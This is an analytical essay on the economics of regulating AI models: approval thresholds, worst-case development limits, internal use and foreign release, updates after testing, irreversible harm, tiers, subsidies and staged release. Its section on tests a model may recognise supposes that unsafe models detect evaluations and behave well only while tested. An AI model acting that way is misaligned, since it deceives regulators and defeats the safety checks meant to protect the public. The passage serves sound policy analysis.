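Under Tsoy's assumptions, a weak requirement on the creator may also achieve little. Suppose each specialist wants 100 units of safety work and the creator supplies 30, so each specialist adds 70. If the regulator makes the creator supply 50, each specialist adds 50 and the total is still 100. Only a requirement above 100 makes the products safer. But a very strict requirement could drive the creator out of the market, and very strict rules for specialists could make them stop using the model.

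Requirements can therefore backfire, depending on how the market works. In both models, a requirement on the creator does not make products less safe, which is a reason to include the creator in any rule. Neither model is a good guide to the rarest and worst risks. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic harm and assumes perfect enforcement, and customers in Laufer and colleagues' game always pay more for a safer product.

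### A limit on development

A regulator may also be unable to check what a developer has learned. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a developer that learns privately, as it develops a technology, whether the technology is beneficial or harmful. Development cannot be undone, and the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether it can learn anything at all. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best worst-case outcome.

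The proposal is to charge the developer a fixed fee to begin, charge nothing more as development continues, and set a hard limit on how much development is allowed. Below that limit, the developer can respond to what it learns. It always wants at least as much development as the regulator does, so if it stops because of bad news, the regulator would have wanted it to stop too.

The limit protects against "weak optimism." Suppose the prior probability that a technology is safe is 0.9, and a harmful technology has a 10% chance of causing a visible disaster at each step of development. After ten steps without a disaster, the probability that it is safe rises to 0.96. A developer that needs only 0.9 will continue, while a regulator that needs 0.99 would have stopped it. Reaching 0.99 would take 23 steps without a disaster, and if the technology were harmful, a disaster would probably happen before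 then.

For AI, this suggests requiring little evidence for small-scale research and a lot when the possible harm becomes large. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the regulator should adjust the limit as it learns more itself, not as the developer becomes more confident. They see this as an argument for expertise inside the regulator. Their result applies best when outsiders can't verify the developer's evidence. If the regulator can repeat the tests, it learns from the results too, and a good result can justify a higher limit.

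### Use inside the company and release abroad

An AI developer may be able to earn money from using its model internally, even without approval. Suppose the developer that values release at 100 could earn 80 this way. Approval would then add only 20, so the developer would not pay 20 for a test with a 91% chance of success.

If the rule covers only release, the regulator has a reason to set a lower standard or require a cheaper test, because under a strict rule the developer would keep using an untested model internally. If internal use also requires approval, the developer again has 100 at stake, and the regulator can demand more. This second rule is much harder to enforce. Salvador treats unapproved internal use as one of the main threats to his plan and recommends better protection and rewards for whistleblowers.

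Release in another country has a similar effect. If 80 of the 100 comes from countries without an approval rule, the developer has only 20 to gain from testing for the country that has one. A small country acting alone will therefore lose applicants at a standard that the United States or the European Union could maintain. It may also gain little safety, since people abroad could use the same model to attack its computer systems. So the best standard is lower for one country than for a group of countries that apply the same rule.

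The possibility of release elsewhere also affects politics. Salvador worries that the United States could lose its lead over China because of the time and cost of approval, and notes that no developer's lead in AI lasts longer than a year. This is a reason to make approval fast, though he warns against saving time in ways that make decisions less reliable.

### Models that change after testing

An approved drug remains the same chemical, but AI developers update their models, connect them to new tools and let customers train them further. Salvador points out that a company could even remove a model's safety training after approval, perhaps because the model performed better without it.

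Evidence about such a product goes out of date. Suppose a model reaches a posterior of 0.99, and each update has a 5% chance of making the test results worthless. After ten updates, there is a 60% chance that the results still apply. If a model whose results no longer apply returns to the untested prior of 0.9, the overall posterior falls to about 0.95.

Extreme certainty is hardly worth paying for if it lasts only a few months. Frequent changes therefore lower the best standard for the first test and strengthen the case for repeated, smaller tests, which must be much cheaper than the first. If a developer spreads one test costing 20 over five versions, it pays 4 per version. A full test of every version would cost 20 each time, enough to end some products or discourage useful security updates.

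### Harm that cannot be undone

The best standard is higher when harm is irreversible, as it is for other products, and for AI the difference can be very large. If a bad release does 99 times as much harm as a good one does good, the break-even belief is 0.99. If the developer could withdraw a bad model after a tenth of the harm, the break-even belief would be 0.91, barely above the prior in the example.

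How the developer releases the model therefore matters as much as what the model can do. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, anyone can keep a copy, and no authority can recall every copy. The same is true if someone steals the weights, which can happen before release. Publishing a dangerous model's weights should require stronger evidence than providing access through the company's own service, and protection against theft should begin during training, as Salvador recommends.

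### Tests that a model may recognise

Unlike a drug, an AI model might recognise that it is being tested and behave more safely than it would in normal use.

Suppose the regulator needs to raise its probability that a model is safe from 0.9 to 0.99. If every safe model passes, the regulator needs a test that no more than about 9% of unsafe models pass. If half of the unsafe models recognise the test and behave well, at least half will pass, however good the test is at catching the others. A pass can then raise the probability to at most about 0.95. Repeating the test won't help, because a model that recognises it once will probably recognise it again.

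Because a model may recognize that it is being tested, the regulator should demand more from a test result before trusting the model, but raising the required standard would not by itself produce better evidence. If the standard were above 0.95, nobody could meet it with this test, so nobody would pay for the test. The regulator should instead ask for different evidence, such as tests that look like ordinary work, an examination of the model's internal processes or records of real use. Until such evidence exists, the regulator has to choose between blocking every model of this kind and accepting more risk than it would like.

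### Tiers, shared costs and staged release

A regulator can reduce the number of developers that give up by asking for less evidence about less dangerous models. Salvador suggests tiers that run from simple reporting to full certification. A limit of one in 1,000 might be enough for a model whose mistakes are easy to correct, while a model that could help someone make a weapon would face a much stricter test.

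The boundaries between tiers are hard to set. Computing power is easy to measure before training, but it is a poor guide to danger, and its price is falling. Salvador cites a projection that training a model with the capabilities implied by his threshold, which cost more than $150 million in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028. Fixed boundaries would then bring in many small developers that could never afford full certification, and more efficient training could leave dangerous models below the boundaries. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules because a company caught by mistake only has to do extra paperwork, but a mistake matters much more when it leads to a $30 million test. Developers may also keep a model just below a boundary to avoid the next tier.

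Sharing the cost of tests makes the standard cheaper to meet without changing it. The developer that valued approval at 20 could expect about 18 from testing, so a subsidy of 2 would be enough to persuade it to test. The developer that valued approval at 100 would have tested anyway, so subsidizing it would waste money. Salvador proposes using applicants' fees to support small and new companies. In Tsoy's model, subsidizing safety work raises both safety and profits. The subsidy should go to the specialists when they do some of the safety work themselves, and to the creator when they leave all of it to the creator.

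A public set of tests could save even more than a subsidy, since every developer could use it. If it cut the cost of a test from 20 to 5, a developer would need to value approval at only about 5.5. But developers could train their models to pass tests they had seen, so the regulator would have to keep some of them secret and replace them regularly.

Staged release gets evidence from real use. The developer first offers the model to a small group, and the regulator allows more users if nothing serious goes wrong. If 10,000 people each make 30 requests a day, they produce 3 million trials in ten days, enough to bound a failure rate at one in a million if someone notices every failure. The developer earns money in the meantime, and the model has less chance to detect a test because the requests are real.

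Staged release works best for frequent, visible and reversible failures. The first users may be more careful or better intentioned than later ones, and an attacker may wait until the model has more users. Staged release also doesn't protect against a single catastrophic failure, which could happen in the first group. If a model could cause such a failure, the regulator needs its strongest evidence before anyone outside the company uses it. Tiers and shared costs can still help, but a small first stage can't replace the test. A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can stage the release only before publication, because afterwards it can't limit who uses the model.
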